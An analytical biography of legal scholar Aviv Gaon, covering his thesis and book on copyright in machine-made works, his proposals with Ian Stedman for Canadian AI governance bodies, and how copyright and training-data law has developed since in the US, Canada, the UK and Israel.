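# Aviv Gaon: career and work in intellectual property and AI law

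## Education, legal practice and doctorate, to 2020

Aviv Gaon is an Israeli legal scholar who works on intellectual property and artificial intelligence (AI) law. He is an associate professor at the Harry Radzyner Law School of Reichman University, a private university in Herzliya, north of Tel Aviv. He is also the University Secretary, who supports the university's governance and its board of directors. He is known mainly for his 2021 book, *The Future of Copyright in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, about whether copyright should protect writing, art and music generated by computer programs and, if so, who should own the rights. *Book review* (2022), published on the intellectual property law blog The IPKat, highlighted his remark that AI writing has no "soul", because the program only guesses which word is probably appropriate without understanding any of them. He has also written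 on AI governance in Canada and on driverless cars.

### Some copyright basics

Copyright gives a work's author control over copying it for a limited time. The author is the person who originates the work and is usually its first owner, though many countries give ownership of an employee's work to the employer. A work must also be original, and countries set different standards for originality. The standard American example is the US Supreme Court's 1991 decision in *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service*. Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, published a white-pages directory of its subscribers. Feist, which published directories for larger areas, copied more than a thousand of the listings without permission. The Court held that Rural's effort in collecting the listings was not enough for copyright. The author must have created the work independently and with at least a little creativity,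 and an alphabetical list of names, towns and telephone numbers has none. In *CCH Canadian v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004), Canada's Supreme Court adopted a different test, which requires skill and judgment but not creativity. Moral rights are separate from financial rights. They let authors insist on being named and object when someone distorts their work, often even after they have sold the copyright. The public domain consists of everything nobody owns, including old works whose protection has expired and bare facts, such as the numbers in Rural's directory.

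These rules assume that the author is human. The originality test requires somebody's creative choices, and when a program paints a picture from a one-line request, it is unclear whose they were. In most countries protection lasts for a set number of years after the author's death, a term that cannot be calculated for a program. Moral rights protect a person's name and reputation. If no person counts as the author, the picture may fall into the public domain, where a rival can sell copies without paying whoever built or ran the program. Eyal Brook, in *Copyright, Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Nature of the Creative Process*, an article in Hebrew, argues that the human creator's shrinking and sometimes absent role undermines the basic principles of copyright law and calls for rethinking the rules and presumptions for such works. Gaon chose this problem for his doctorate after some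 years in a different branch of law.

### Law school, practice and the turn to intellectual property

Gaon took his first two degrees at the Interdisciplinary Center (IDC) Herzliya, as Reichman University was called until 2021. The fullest account of those years is *Aviv Gaon*, a short biography he posted as a doctoral student. It lists an LL.B. in law and government, with distinction, and an LL.M. He entered the master's programme in his third year, through an accelerated track for excellent students. During that time he also joined the editorial board of the IDC law review, and he later became its editor. The biography does not date the degrees, but other records indicate roughly when he studied. He was taking a course at IDC in 2006, and his *Selected Publications & Conferences* includes a 2009 article in the law review on trends in interpreting contracts, written with Danielle Amir, Raanan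 Ben-Ishay and Yaniv Cohen.

After his studies he joined the Israeli law firm FBC & Co as an associate in its competition and antitrust department. He became a member of the Israel Bar Association in 2011. Besides competition law, the rules against cartels and the abuse of monopoly power, his practice covered mergers, class actions, arbitration and commercial disputes. His current Reichman University profile, *Prof. Aviv Gaon*, still lists competition law as one of his three fields, although none of the publication titles it lists mentions the subject. Before he left for Toronto he also held several teaching positions at the Radzyner Law School and directed its annual moot court programme, in which students argue made-up cases in simulated court hearings.

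Lior Zemer, a copyright scholar at the school, drew Gaon into academic life. In the acknowledgments of his thesis, *Artificially Intelligent Copyright* (2019), Gaon recalls sitting in the first row of Zemer's 2006 course on jurisprudence, the philosophy of law. He writes that without Zemer he would never have dreamed of a doctorate.

Eight years after that course, the two men organised a conference together. Radzyner Law School's *The Measure of Intellectual Property* (2014), the programme for the event on 10 and 11 March, lists "Dr. Lior Zemer and Adv. Aviv Gaon" as organisers ("Adv." means advocate, the Israeli title for a practising lawyer). The conference marked the eightieth anniversary of the Reinhold Cohn Group, an intellectual property firm, and Gaon records a grant of 20,000 US dollars from the firm. The guest list was strong for a lawyer without a doctorate. Wendy Gordon of Boston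 University spoke on the concept of harm in copyright, Reto Hilty of the Max Planck Institute spoke on the future of copyright in Europe, and Ada Yonath, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, gave a keynote on how basic science leads to medicine.

The most important speaker for Gaon was David Vaver, a professor at Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto and an emeritus professor at Oxford, who gave the first talk of the first session, on "User Rights in Intellectual Property". Copyright statutes contain exceptions that let people copy without permission for purposes such as research or criticism; the main one in Canadian law is fair dealing. Lawyers had often treated these exceptions as gaps in the owner's property that should be read narrowly. Vaver described them as rights that belong to the user. A member of Canada's parliament, in a speech on openparliament.ca, credited him with coining the term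 "user's rights", which the country's Supreme Court then adopted unanimously. Gaon writes that the talk inspired the doctoral studies he began the following year.

As far as the programme of the Herzliya talks shows, the initial interest was in copyright and its limits. None of the talks had artificial intelligence in its title. The closest was a talk on disruptive technologies by Dov Greenbaum of Yale, who used 3D printing as his example and asked what patent law could learn from copyright's recent history.

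### The Marrakesh Treaty article

The earliest intellectual property article on Gaon's lists, *Copyright, Disability and Social Inclusion* (Zemer and Gaon, 2015), is also about user rights. Written for the *Journal of Intellectual Property Law & Practice*, it concerns a treaty concluded in Marrakesh in June 2013 for people who are blind, visually impaired or otherwise unable to read print.

A blind reader may need a book in Braille or as a recording. Producing either means copying the book, so without a legal exception a library has to ask the copyright owner first. Each country that joins the Marrakesh Treaty must change its law so that people can make and distribute accessible copies of published works, as Managing IP's *Marrakesh Treaty brought into force by Canada accession* explains. The treaty also allows these copies to be exchanged across borders, so a library need not remake what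 one abroad already has. It took effect on 30 September 2016, three months after the twentieth country joined, according to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO, 2026), the United Nations agency in charge of it. After Albania's accession in 2026, WIPO counted 104 parties, covering 130 of its member states.

Zemer and Gaon start from the odd fact that countries did not need a new treaty to help blind readers. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, and the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property already allow exceptions that cover only certain special cases, do not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and do not unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests. A national exception for disabled readers can meet all three conditions, but the older treaties did not require any country to write one.

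Zemer and Gaon then argue that the Marrakesh Treaty's definitions are too narrow because they cover people who cannot read print but not people with other disabilities, such as deaf people who need captions on films. They therefore expect governments to rethink the definitions before copying them into national law. They extend this expectation to states that have not signed the treaty, because it is humanitarian in nature.

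Zemer and Gaon use the example of Israel, which enacted a law on 19 March 2014, eight days after the Herzliya conference closed, to make works, performances and broadcasts accessible to persons with disabilities. Israel was outside the treaty at the time, and according to the article it was the only non-signatory to amend its copyright law along the treaty's lines. The law also went further than the treaty required by including an exception for disabled people in general. Zemer and Gaon conclude that a treaty should serve as a baseline on which national law can build, and that the boundaries of intellectual property should not depend on international agreements alone.

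This one example may give the argument only limited support. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so the "expectation" on other states is moral, not legal. Israel was also an unusual case, as the article points out. Unlike other Berne countries, it had no exception for disabled people, so its parliament had to write one from the beginning. A country with an older, narrower exception has less reason to start again. Israel also did not stay outside the treaty for long. Its justice ministry was still considering whether to join when the article appeared, and by mid-2016 Israel was among the first twenty countries to do so.

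Helfer, Land and Okediji reviewed how countries have carried out the treaty since 2013 and found that most have kept closely to its text, which has become a de facto global template. This helps readers who cannot use print, since similar laws make it easier to share copies across borders. But it also suggests that most governments did not widen the treaty's definitions as Israel had and as Zemer and Gaon hoped others would.

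### The doctorate in Toronto

Gaon began his doctorate in 2015 at Osgoode Hall Law School, York University, in Toronto. His supervisor was Giuseppina D'Agostino, the founder and director of IP Osgoode, the school's centre for intellectual property and technology. The supervisory committee included Vaver, the guest who had inspired him in Herzliya, and Zemer, who had helped to invite Vaver. Gaon held a fellowship from the ISEF Foundation from 2015 to 2018 and a York University doctoral fellowship from 2016 to 2018. He was also a fellow of IP Osgoode, where he helped to organise conferences, and he kept a link with Herzliya as an adjunct professor. In November 2018, IP Osgoode (2018) announced the members of a York University task force on AI and society, who included Gaon, D'Agostino and Ian Stedman, a fellow doctoral student with whom Gaon would write on AI governance.

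The thesis is dated March 2019 and runs to more than 330 pages before the bibliography. It is about whether an AI system can be an author in copyright law and, if not, who should hold the rights in what it makes. In the acknowledgments, Gaon thanks D'Agostino for encouraging ideas that at the time "seemed irrelevant and maybe even preposterous to many".

That is Gaon's own recollection, and it is believable up to a point. In 2015 the programs that now write and draw on request for the general public did not exist, and a lawyer could fairly have asked which real dispute the project would settle. But others were also studying the question. The first pages of the thesis cite a 2015 article by Burkhard Schafer and colleagues on copyright and what they called machine co-production. Gaon also found audiences well before he finished. He lists a talk at a Tel Aviv University workshop for junior scholars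 in November 2016, under nearly the same title as the finished thesis, and another at Santa Clara in California in March 2017, with the blunter subtitle "Advocating for AI Authorship".

In 2019, according to Reichman University, Gaon won the David Vaver Medal, which IP Osgoode gives for excellence in intellectual property law. When IP Osgoode unveiled the medal, it said the award would go each year to a member of Osgoode's graduating class. Gaon also became deputy editor of the *Intellectual Property Journal*, a peer-reviewed Canadian journal. IP Osgoode's *Carswell's Intellectual Property Journal appoints Dr. Aviv Gaon as Deputy Editor* names D'Agostino as the journal's editor-in-chief and Vaver as its founder. Both the medal and the editorship are marks of standing, but they came from the circle that had trained him, so they are weak evidence of how scholars elsewhere received his thesis.

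His next post was outside that circle, though still in Toronto, at the University of Toronto's Munk School of Global Affairs and Public Policy. Reichman University's English profile lists him as a postdoctoral fellow there in 2019–2020, and IP Osgoode's notice about the journal also mentions a fellowship due to start in the fall. The university's Hebrew profile, *Prof. Aviv Gaon*, instead lists him as a visiting researcher in 2020. The difference may just be a loose translation. Both profiles also list him as running programmes at the law school in Herzliya from 2019, so he seems to have held positions in both countries for a time.

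## The 2019 thesis and 2021 book on the authorship of machine-made works

Gaon does not discuss the ownership of machine-made works until Part III of his thesis. Before that, he asks whether the law could treat a machine as a rights holder, and whether the usual reasons for copyright apply to anything a machine produces.

### Legal personhood for AI

A legal person is anything that can hold legal rights and duties. Gaon answers three objections to giving AI that status, drawing heavily on a 1992 article by the American legal scholar Lawrence Solum.

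One objection is that only human beings deserve rights. Gaon replies that the law already treats companies, and for some purposes ships, as persons. The law has also extended rights to more people over time. Until 1882, for example, English law made a married woman subordinate to her husband's will.

Another argument is that machines lack something essential, such as consciousness, intentions or a soul. Gaon dismisses this as theological and says that legal rights should rest on public policy. He adds that nobody can rule out machines acquiring these qualities later. But he concedes that even the most advanced programs of the time ran on algorithms set by people. He thinks a machine might qualify only once it can act beyond its original code and develop a will of its own.

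The last objection is that AI is property, because people own what they make. Gaon answers that parents make their children but do not own them.

These replies show that the law could make a machine a legal person, but not that it should. A company's legal status is useful to the people who own it, work for it and trade with it. In a footnote, Gaon imagines a critic saying that companies are run by humans and for humans, and he answers that computer programs now run some of them. His answer covers who runs a company but not who benefits from it. He also says that an AI with some legal rights need not have the same rights as a human. The European Parliament had proposed something similar when it asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", but the Commission declined.

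### Which reasons for copyright apply to machines

Gaon then tests four common justifications of intellectual property. On the utilitarian view, copyright makes works more expensive and harder to reuse, and the public accepts this because the prospect of reward encourages people to create more. Programs need no encouragement, but Gaon replies that the people who build and use them do. Gaon also argues that protecting machine-made pictures could help human illustrators, who would otherwise have to compete with pictures anyone can use for free. This may be optimistic, because someone who can generate a thousand pictures in an afternoon might sell them for almost nothing, with or without copyright.

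The second justification comes from the English philosopher John Locke, who held that people own what their labour produces. This favours the programmer at first, but Gaon thinks the programmer's claim weakens as the output moves further from anything the programmer did. He then draws on Locke's view that parents' authority over a child ends when the child reaches the age of reason. By analogy, a machine that could reason would own its work. Gaon supports this by reading Locke's phrases "intelligent agent" and "created beings" as broad enough to cover AI. This is weak support, since Locke was explaining why adults are free and small children are not.

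Personality theories, which go back to Hegel and Kant, hold that intellectual property protects the bond between creators and their works. Gaon accepts that the programs of his day had no such bond, so these theories could apply only to a future machine. Social planning theory holds that intellectual property should serve a good society. Under this theory, he suggests dividing the rights so that the AI is named as the author, while a public body collects the income and spends it on health or education, much as Norway invests its oil revenue.

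For existing programs, then, only the utilitarian and social planning arguments carried much weight, and both of them depend on benefits to people.

### Who would own the picture

Suppose someone types "a lighthouse in a storm, as an old oil painting" into an image program and gets a picture a few seconds later. The thesis predates such programs, but its list of possible authors applies well to the pictures they make.

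The programmer who wrote the software can have copyright in the code, but the programmer's claim to a picture the software makes is harder to settle. The picture would not exist without the programmer's work, and Gaon notes that a rule in the programmer's favour would need little change to the law. He says some countries already have such a rule, including the United Kingdom. A British statute of 1988 gives authorship of a computer-generated work to whoever made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". In *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games*, an English judge applied that rule to video games and ruled for the designer, holding that players contribute no artistic skill or labour to the images on the screen.

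But the programmer of the image software has never heard of this lighthouse. Pamela Samuelson, an American copyright scholar on whom Gaon often relies, objected that such a rule would give programmers rights to everything their programs could ever generate, although they can predict the results no better than anyone else. They have usually been paid for the program already. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because users would have a reason to hide where their pictures came from. As a compromise, Gaon considers a weaker right in the output, lasting no more than five years.

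The user had the idea for the picture and asked for it. When software works like a pen, as a word processor does, the user is plainly the author, but one line of text is a much smaller contribution. Jane Ginsburg, another American copyright scholar, points out that Pope Julius II may have commissioned the Sistine Chapel ceiling, but Michelangelo was its author. Gaon's best argument for the user, which he takes from Samuelson, is the practical one that the user is in the best position to bring the picture to the public. That seems to be a reason to make the user the owner, not the author, since a publisher brings a novel to the public without writing any of it.

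For the programmer and the user to be joint authors, American law requires that both intend to merge their contributions into one work, but they have probably never met. Canadian and British law require only that they collaborate and that their contributions cannot be told apart. Even so, if one programmer has a share, everyone else who wrote part of the software can ask for one too.

The program set the colours, the height of the waves and the position of the lighthouse. Bruce Boyden, whose work Gaon cites, argues that when the programmer could not predict the result and the user only pressed a button, the computer truly "authored" it. That leaves no legal person to receive the copyright. Gaon writes that nobody was proposing to give copyright to AI at that stage of the technology.

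The picture might also have no author and fall into the public domain. Gaon thought that American and Canadian law already tended toward this result. It would add to the stock of free works, but Samuelson saw a danger that users who could not own a picture might keep it to themselves or pretend that they had painted it.

Some scholars try to avoid the choice with a legal fiction. In American law, an employer counts as the author of a "work made for hire", usually something an employee produced as part of the job. Annemarie Bridy would extend the rule to treat the programmer as the machine's employer, while Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid would give that role to the user. Gaon objects that this makes the machine an employee and so gives it a legal status without anyone having argued that it should have one. He also considers state ownership, which he finds unwieldy and open to censorship.

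### The five conclusions

Part IV of the thesis opens with what Gaon takes from all this. He draws five conclusions:

- Programmers should not be the authors of what their programs produce. They should keep any patents they qualify for, and copyright in the program itself for a limited time.
- Users should be the authors for an interim period, until machines can create independently.
- Programmers and users who want to share the rights should do so by licence, without becoming joint authors.
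- Machine-made works should carry limited moral rights, namely attribution and integrity.
- Works that fit none of these categories should go to the public domain, which he regards as a benefit.

The first conclusion is hard to reconcile with an earlier chapter, where he wrote that giving authorship to the programmer by default was "both normatively and doctrinally justified", although he wanted exceptions and a shorter term. In Part IV he calls the same model "misguided and unwarranted". He does not explain the change, but the arguments about prediction and payment are probably the reason for it.

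The fourth is the most unusual. The lighthouse picture would have to carry the program's name, and nobody could falsify it or pass it off as a human painting. Gaon admits that a program has no honour or reputation to injure, so the rights would at first serve to prevent deception. They would exist for the machine's sake only later, if machines became attached to their works. For the near future, this is closer to a labelling rule than to conventional moral rights. It also leaves a practical gap, since a program cannot complain when someone removes its name.

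Gaon had planned to write something different. He says he began Part III with "a very specific model for AI authorship in mind", under which programs would immediately be recognised as authors, with limited rights, as long as their works were original and creative. He wanted to help the public. He describes himself as a "pro-public domain scholar", and he thought that giving authorship to the machine would leave less for programmers and users to claim as their own.

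He gave up the plan, which he later called "very optimistic", after reading more of the literature. He decided that "AI" was too general a term and that it would be wrong to treat every program that generates something as an AI author. Countries also differed too much in their ideals for copyright and their legal structures.

### A higher bar for originality

The picture also has to be original, whoever the author is. Gaon wants a single test of originality for humans and machines, stricter than the present one.

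Gaon begins his case for equal treatment with how generous courts have been to human authors. In 1951 an American appeals court said that a copyist's bad eyesight, or a shock from a clap of thunder, could change a copy enough to earn copyright. Israel's Supreme Court protected the scholar Elisha Qimron's work in joining and deciphering fragments of the Dead Sea Scrolls. Gaon is sure that the court would have refused protection if a computer had done the same job. He also rejects the view that an author must intend to create a work, because randomness may turn out to be important to machine creativity.

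Gaon's case for a stricter copyright test follows from applying the same test to human and machine works. If machine output can have copyright and the standard stays low, many more works will be protected and the public will have fewer to use freely. He would therefore require more creativity, and he would like different countries to apply similar standards. One model is patent law, which refuses inventions that would be obvious to a skilled person in the field. Under that approach, a picture would have to depart from convention, so an ordinary picture of a lighthouse in a storm might not qualify, whether a person or a program made it. Simple computer programs would also lose copyright, and their makers would have to rely on contracts and trade secrets. Gaon says that Qimron would have lost under this stricter test.

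In *Originality Proxies* (2011), an article mainly about photographs, Eva Subotnick had argued against raising copyright's originality standard. She thinks courts cannot explain what makes a work original in itself and rely instead on substitutes, such as the author's account of how the work was made or a comparison with other works. In her view, a higher standard would not fix this, and it would make lawsuits harder to predict and give judges more room to rule on taste. It could also cost creators money, because many of them fund ambitious work with the income from simple work.

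Gaon takes these objections seriously but answers some better than others. On taste, he suggests that courts look more at how someone made a work and less at the result. He also cites Joseph Miller, who argues that a judge can ask whether a work departs from convention without asking whether it is good. On income, he accepts the loss, at least for basic programs, which he thinks have enough protection without copyright. He has no real answer on uncertainty, and his suggestion that courts look at the process may add to it because, as he points out elsewhere in the thesis, programmers often cannot explain how a machine-learning system reached its result. Courts would therefore have little evidence about the process in the cases he cares about.

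Ryan Abbott, whose work Gaon uses, predicted that once inventive machines set the standard for what is obvious in patent law, people will rarely be able to meet it. A copyright test based on departure from convention could create the same problem. If programs can produce every conventional picture and many unconventional ones, human illustrators may struggle to pass the test, even though Gaon wanted copyright to help them compete.

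### The 2021 book and its critics

Gaon turned the thesis into a book, *The Future of Copyright in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Edward Elgar, 2021). Its eleven chapters, in three parts, keep much of the thesis's order, from the concept of AI through personhood and theory to authorship. Judging by the chapter titles, the book expands access to training data from a subsection into a chapter and drops the separate closing chapter on a new copyright standard. It ends with "The AI author", which was also the title of the thesis section containing the five conclusions.

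Readers have interpreted the book differently. Peter Menell of the University of California, Berkeley, describes it in his endorsement as favouring AI authorship. The thesis is more cautious, at least about the near future, although Gaon asks readers in its abstract to give up the idea that only human creations deserve copyright. The last chapter's title fits either interpretation.

In her review for The IPKat, Hayleigh Bosher describes the book as more a survey of options than an argument for one of them. She reports that it sets out to refute the main objections to AI personhood, then considers whether the author should be the programmer, the user, the AI or no one, and whether AI should have moral rights. It also includes changes to the originality standard among several possible amendments to the law. Bosher is doubtful about machine creativity because well-known examples, such as the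 2016 film *Sunspring*, involved "an incredible amount of human input". She praises the discussion of authorship as thorough and thoughtful, but recommends the book most strongly to people following the British debate on training data. She says little about whether its arguments about authorship succeed.

Essex Law School held the book's launch online on 24 January 2022, according to the University of Essex's *The Future of Copyright in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Poddtoppen's podcast page, *The future of copyright in the age of aai*, lists the discussants as Menell, Stavroula Karapapa of Essex and Gaon's former supervisor D'Agostino.

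Carys Craig (2021), at Osgoode, makes a clear opposing case in *The AI-Copyright Challenge*. She argues that copyright should keep its purposes in balance when a new technology disrupts it. She sees those purposes as centred on authorship and the public interest, and concludes that AI output cannot have copyright. She and Gaon both care about the public domain, but she would leave the lighthouse free for everyone, while Gaon, in the thesis, would give it to the user for now if it passed the harder originality test. Craig's rule is simpler and does not require judges to measure creativity in a machine's work. Its weakness, which Samuelson identified, is that users may hide the machine's part to claim the copyright.

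### The 2019 forecasts and the law since

Gaon ended his conclusions by predicting that courts or legislators would accept that original computer-generated works can have copyright, even with no human influence. He was less confident about ownership. He thought the rules would stay much the same in the coming years, but that within a decade the law might recognise users as authors of the output of highly developed programs.

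The United States has moved away from the first prediction. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register the copyright in a picture with his program as its only author. In March 2025 a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that American copyright requires a human author, and a year later the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The US Copyright Office had concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone do not give users enough control over the result to count as its authors. Users can claim only what they add, arrange or alter, so probably nobody would own the copyright in the lighthouse picture in the United States.

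The United Kingdom's 1988 rule on computer-generated works already fit his first prediction when he made it. But in December 2024 the government opened a consultation that included the option of abolishing that protection. It is also unclear whether the user or the software company makes the "arrangements" for a picture like the lighthouse. Israel's Copyright Act of 2007 has no similar rule and does not define originality. Israeli courts follow the creativity test from *Feist*, which a user who typed one line might struggle to pass.

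The prediction about users, which runs to 2029, has some support from a Chinese ruling. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised a user as the author of a picture he had made with the image program Stable Diffusion. He had chosen a long series of prompts and adjusted the settings until he got the result he wanted. The court treated those choices as his intellectual contribution, which would be harder to show for a picture made from a one-line prompt.

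## Proposals on AI governance and training data from the Toronto years

While finishing his thesis, Gaon also wrote about how governments should oversee AI as a whole. In 2019, he and Ian Stedman, who held a fellowship in AI law and ethics at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, published *A Call to Action* in the *Alberta Law Review*. The paper argued that Canada needed a plan for governing AI to accompany its spending on the technology, which included $125 million for research and talent in the 2017 federal budget.

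The article concentrates on near-term problems rather than predictions about machines taking over. Programs can pick up bias from their users or from unbalanced data, as when developers train face recognition mostly on white faces. Sellers can also use algorithms to match one another's prices. This may not be a crime in Canada, because a cartel offence requires proof that the competitors agreed. Gaon would have known of this difficulty from his years in competition law. The article also calls for a ban on AI making life-and-death decisions by itself.

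### Two new public bodies

The model includes education. Schools would teach the social and moral side of technology from the primary years, and professions would update their codes of conduct. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which already managed the federal AI funding, would help lead the discussion because it was nonpartisan.

The everyday regulator would be an Agency for Responsible and Ethical AI (AREA). It would report to a minister and cover both government and business. Gaon and Stedman took its main tasks from a proposal by the American computer scientist Ben Shneiderman for a national algorithm safety board. The agency would approve riskier algorithms before use, audit them while they were in use, and report on serious failures. It would also run an online register showing who made each approved system and what it was for.

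Gaon and Stedman proposed an Emerging Technology Advisory Commissioner (ETAC) who would report to Parliament. The leaders of all the recognised parties would have to approve the appointment. The commissioner would assemble panels of experts, publish reports, answer Parliament's questions and advise individual members in confidence, but would not investigate complaints. The nearest Canadian model was the Parliamentary Budget Officer, who gives legislators independent financial analysis. Gaon and Stedman thought Canada might need the post only while AI was changing so quickly.

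Suppose the immigration department wanted a program to sort visa applications. It would have to consult the commissioner, who could criticise the plan but not veto it, and it would need the agency's approval if the program was risky enough. It would have to publish reports from both bodies before using the program. The agency would enter the program in the register and later check how it was working.

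This arrangement gives Parliament its own source of advice, so members need not depend on what ministers tell them. But the independent body can only advise, while the body that can refuse approval answers to a minister who may also want the AI industry to grow. According to the article, the government would also struggle to hire enough experts because it cannot match company salaries.

### "Policy first"

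Gaon and Stedman wanted "policy first, then law", meaning that the government would start with policies it could revise quickly and turn them into laws once people knew more about the technology and agreed on what to do. They thought general laws written in 2019 would rest on too little information. They cited the European Union's 2016 data protection regulation as a warning. They read it as forcing companies to explain their algorithms, which the makers of machine-learning systems cannot always do, and they feared that heavy regulation of data would slow innovation.

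The agency Gaon and Stedman proposed would need a statute, because a guideline alone does not let a regulator stop a company from using an algorithm. The details could be flexible, such as how risky a system must be before it needs approval and which systems can stay off the register, but they would largely decide how strict the agency was. Gaon and Stedman also expected "tremendous corporate pressure" against oversight and considered Canada's lobbying and campaign finance laws weak. That seems to be a reason to put more into law at the start, since a minister can change a policy without a vote in Parliament.

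### What Canada did next

The federal government took a policy-first approach to its own use of AI. In 2019 the Treasury Board, which sets rules for the public service, issued a directive on automated decisions. It requires departments to assess a system's likely impact before using it, with stricter requirements for riskier systems. Gaon and Stedman had praised the early work on the tool for these assessments and wanted their agency to use something like it.

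For business, the government proposed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. The act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, while AREA would have required them to get approval first. Its AI and data commissioner would have been an official in the industry ministry, without ETAC's independence. Critics objected that one ministry would be both promoting AI and policing it. The bill also left much of its content to later regulations, so Parliament was asked to approve it without knowing exactly which systems it would cover. It lapsed in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended.

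The next government took a narrower approach. On 4 June 2026 it released a national strategy with six "pillars", the first of which is protecting Canadians and their democracy (Promislow, Burns and colleagues, 2026, *Canada's AI for All Strategy*). *New federal AI strategy looks to close 'adoption gap,' build public trust* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that the strategy promised free AI training and legislation on particular concerns, such as chatbot safety and surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to set each customer's price. The strategy includes $2.3 billion in spending, according to *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending* (Riehl, 2026), but gives few details of new privacy rules. *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (Baxter, 2026) also found that it gives few timelines.

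This approach again puts policy first, with laws to follow. It is harder to defend now than in 2019, when few people had used a chatbot that could write an essay and Gaon and Stedman could fairly say that AI was in its infancy.

### Copyright and access to training data

Gaon and Stedman also wanted Canada to change its copyright law, which they thought could hold back AI. A developer who trains a program on books or photographs normally has to copy them first, which may infringe copyright. Gaon covers the problem in more detail in the thesis, noting that Canadian courts had already ruled against companies that used automated programs to collect material from other firms' websites. CarGurus, a car-listing service, took photographs of vehicles from dealers' sites and argued that this was fair dealing. The court disagreed, partly because the purpose was commercial and the service showed the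 whole photographs.

The article says that fair dealing never covers commercial purposes. The thesis is more accurate, citing Vaver's view that commercial research can qualify and a Supreme Court statement that such research may be less fair than research for charity. In Canada, a company training a program for sale can therefore argue fair dealing, but it cannot safely rely on that argument.

This uncertainty favours large companies. Drawing on the American scholar Amanda Levendowski, Gaon points out that Facebook has its users' posts and pictures, and that Google can make licensing deals with news agencies. A start-up has neither option and may not be able to afford a lawsuit. It can use works that are free, but these are often old or unrepresentative. Books from the early 1920s contain the prejudices of their time, and *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* is of little use to a program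 that analyses what consumers want today. Even Wikipedia, which is free and current, has mostly male editors. On this view, copyright can make AI more biased and the AI industry less competitive.

Michael Geist, a Canadian copyright scholar, suggested opening up the list of purposes that fair dealing allows, as in American fair use, or adding a specific exception for data mining. Gaon calls broader fair dealing "the wrong path for Canada" because courts decide fair use case by case. Developers would not know in advance what they could do, and wealthy companies could best afford to find out in court. He also worries about human authors, since a program trained on an artist's style could be used to sell cheap substitutes for the artist's work. And it seems odd to let a company copy millions of books for free when an ordinary reader has to pay for one.

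His alternative is a copyright exception specifically for data mining and AI training. It could distinguish commercial uses from uses that serve the public, and developers could owe royalties for using the data to build commercial algorithms. The government could also supply data for social causes. The 2021 book repeats this proposal almost word for word. The IPKat's review called the proposal a sensible way to balance the interests of developers and copyright owners, while the British government was planning its own exception.

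Near the end of the thesis, Gaon adds that if the law lets developers train on other people's works, the public should have access to what the programs then create. Otherwise, he says, the exception would only strengthen the major corporations.

The aim is reasonable, but the parts do not fit together well. In one chapter Gaon compares the royalties to an American scheme for home audio recording, which compensated copyright owners, but in another he wants part of the AI companies' revenue to benefit the public, which is a different claim on the same money. A royalty would also burden the start-ups the exception is meant to help, unless it rose with a company's income. Gaon does not define "access". If it means free use, it conflicts with his proposal to give users authorship of what they generate, since nearly every such work would come from a program trained under the exception.

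Gaon admits that tracking the data would be very difficult and perhaps unrealistic. He suggests using a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, and gives the example of the Earth Bank of Codes, a project to register the genetic sequences of species in the Amazon basin. Books, songs and pictures could go on a similar register. The register might establish who owns a song and whether a developer copied it, but it would not show how much the song contributed to a particular output, because training blends the influence of millions of works. A flat levy on commercial developers would avoid this problem, though little-used authors would receive as much as important ones unless someone found another way to divide the money.

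### IP Osgoode's submission and Canadian law

Canada was reviewing its Copyright Act while Gaon was writing. IP Osgoode sent the parliamentary committee a submission dated 10 December 2018, which Gaon says advocated a data exception in the Act. He attributes the submission to IP Osgoode in his thesis, while he and Stedman attribute it to D'Agostino in their article. Gaon is not named as an author in either, so the submission is evidence of the centre's position but only indirect evidence of his. Microsoft and the Canadian company Element AI asked for similar exceptions.

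The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry, Science and Technology received 192 briefs, heard 263 witnesses and made 36 recommendations. One was to amend the Act to make it easier to use works for "informational analysis", which would include AI training. Another was to open up the list of fair dealing purposes, the change Gaon opposed.

The government consulted on copyright and AI instead of legislating, first through a paper (Government of Canada, 2021) and then through a consultation on generative AI in late 2023. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Canada's changing AI copyright policy discourse* (2024) describes the official message over these years as far from consistent. According to Law360's *Feds release report on stakeholder concerns regarding copyright and generative AI policies*, technology companies responding to the second consultation were more likely to want clearer permission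 to mine data, while creators wanted licences and payment. Some respondents discussed compulsory licensing, under which developers could use works without asking but would pay a royalty. This is close to Gaon's plan for commercial training, but many respondents preferred voluntary licences, which let an owner refuse.

Canada's 50-page AI strategy of 2026 does not contain the word "copyright", although the AI minister had promised to address the subject, according to Global News' *Canada's AI strategy doesn't mention copyright. Ottawa says 'stay tuned'* (2026). News and cultural groups then asked the government to take a position, The Canadian Press reported in *News, cultural groups want clarity on copyright* (2026). The government introduced changes to the Copyright Act in December, but the reported change was on a different subject. NCR Now's *Ottawa introduces resale right so visual artists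 earn* (2026) describes a right for artists to earn money when their work is resold.

Canadian developers still depend largely on fair dealing, and the uncertainty Gaon described in 2019 remains. Several of the country's largest news organisations sued OpenAI in Ontario in November 2024 for using their articles, so a court may resolve that uncertainty before Parliament does.

### Israel and other countries

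Israel has gone further towards allowing free training. Its Copyright Act of 2007 replaced fair dealing with a fair use rule modelled on the American one. In December 2022 the Justice Ministry published an opinion that this rule generally permits developers to copy protected works for machine learning, including for commercial products. The main exception is a program trained only on one author's works to compete with that author. The opinion covers only training, so what the program later produces may still infringe.

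This gives a start-up in Tel Aviv more reassurance than one in Toronto has, and it addresses Gaon's worry about barriers to entry at no cost to the developer. But it includes neither royalties nor public access. The exception for single authors gives illustrators little protection, since a program trained on the work of ten thousand illustrators can compete with each of them. A ministry's opinion does not bind the courts, so an Israeli judge could still disagree.

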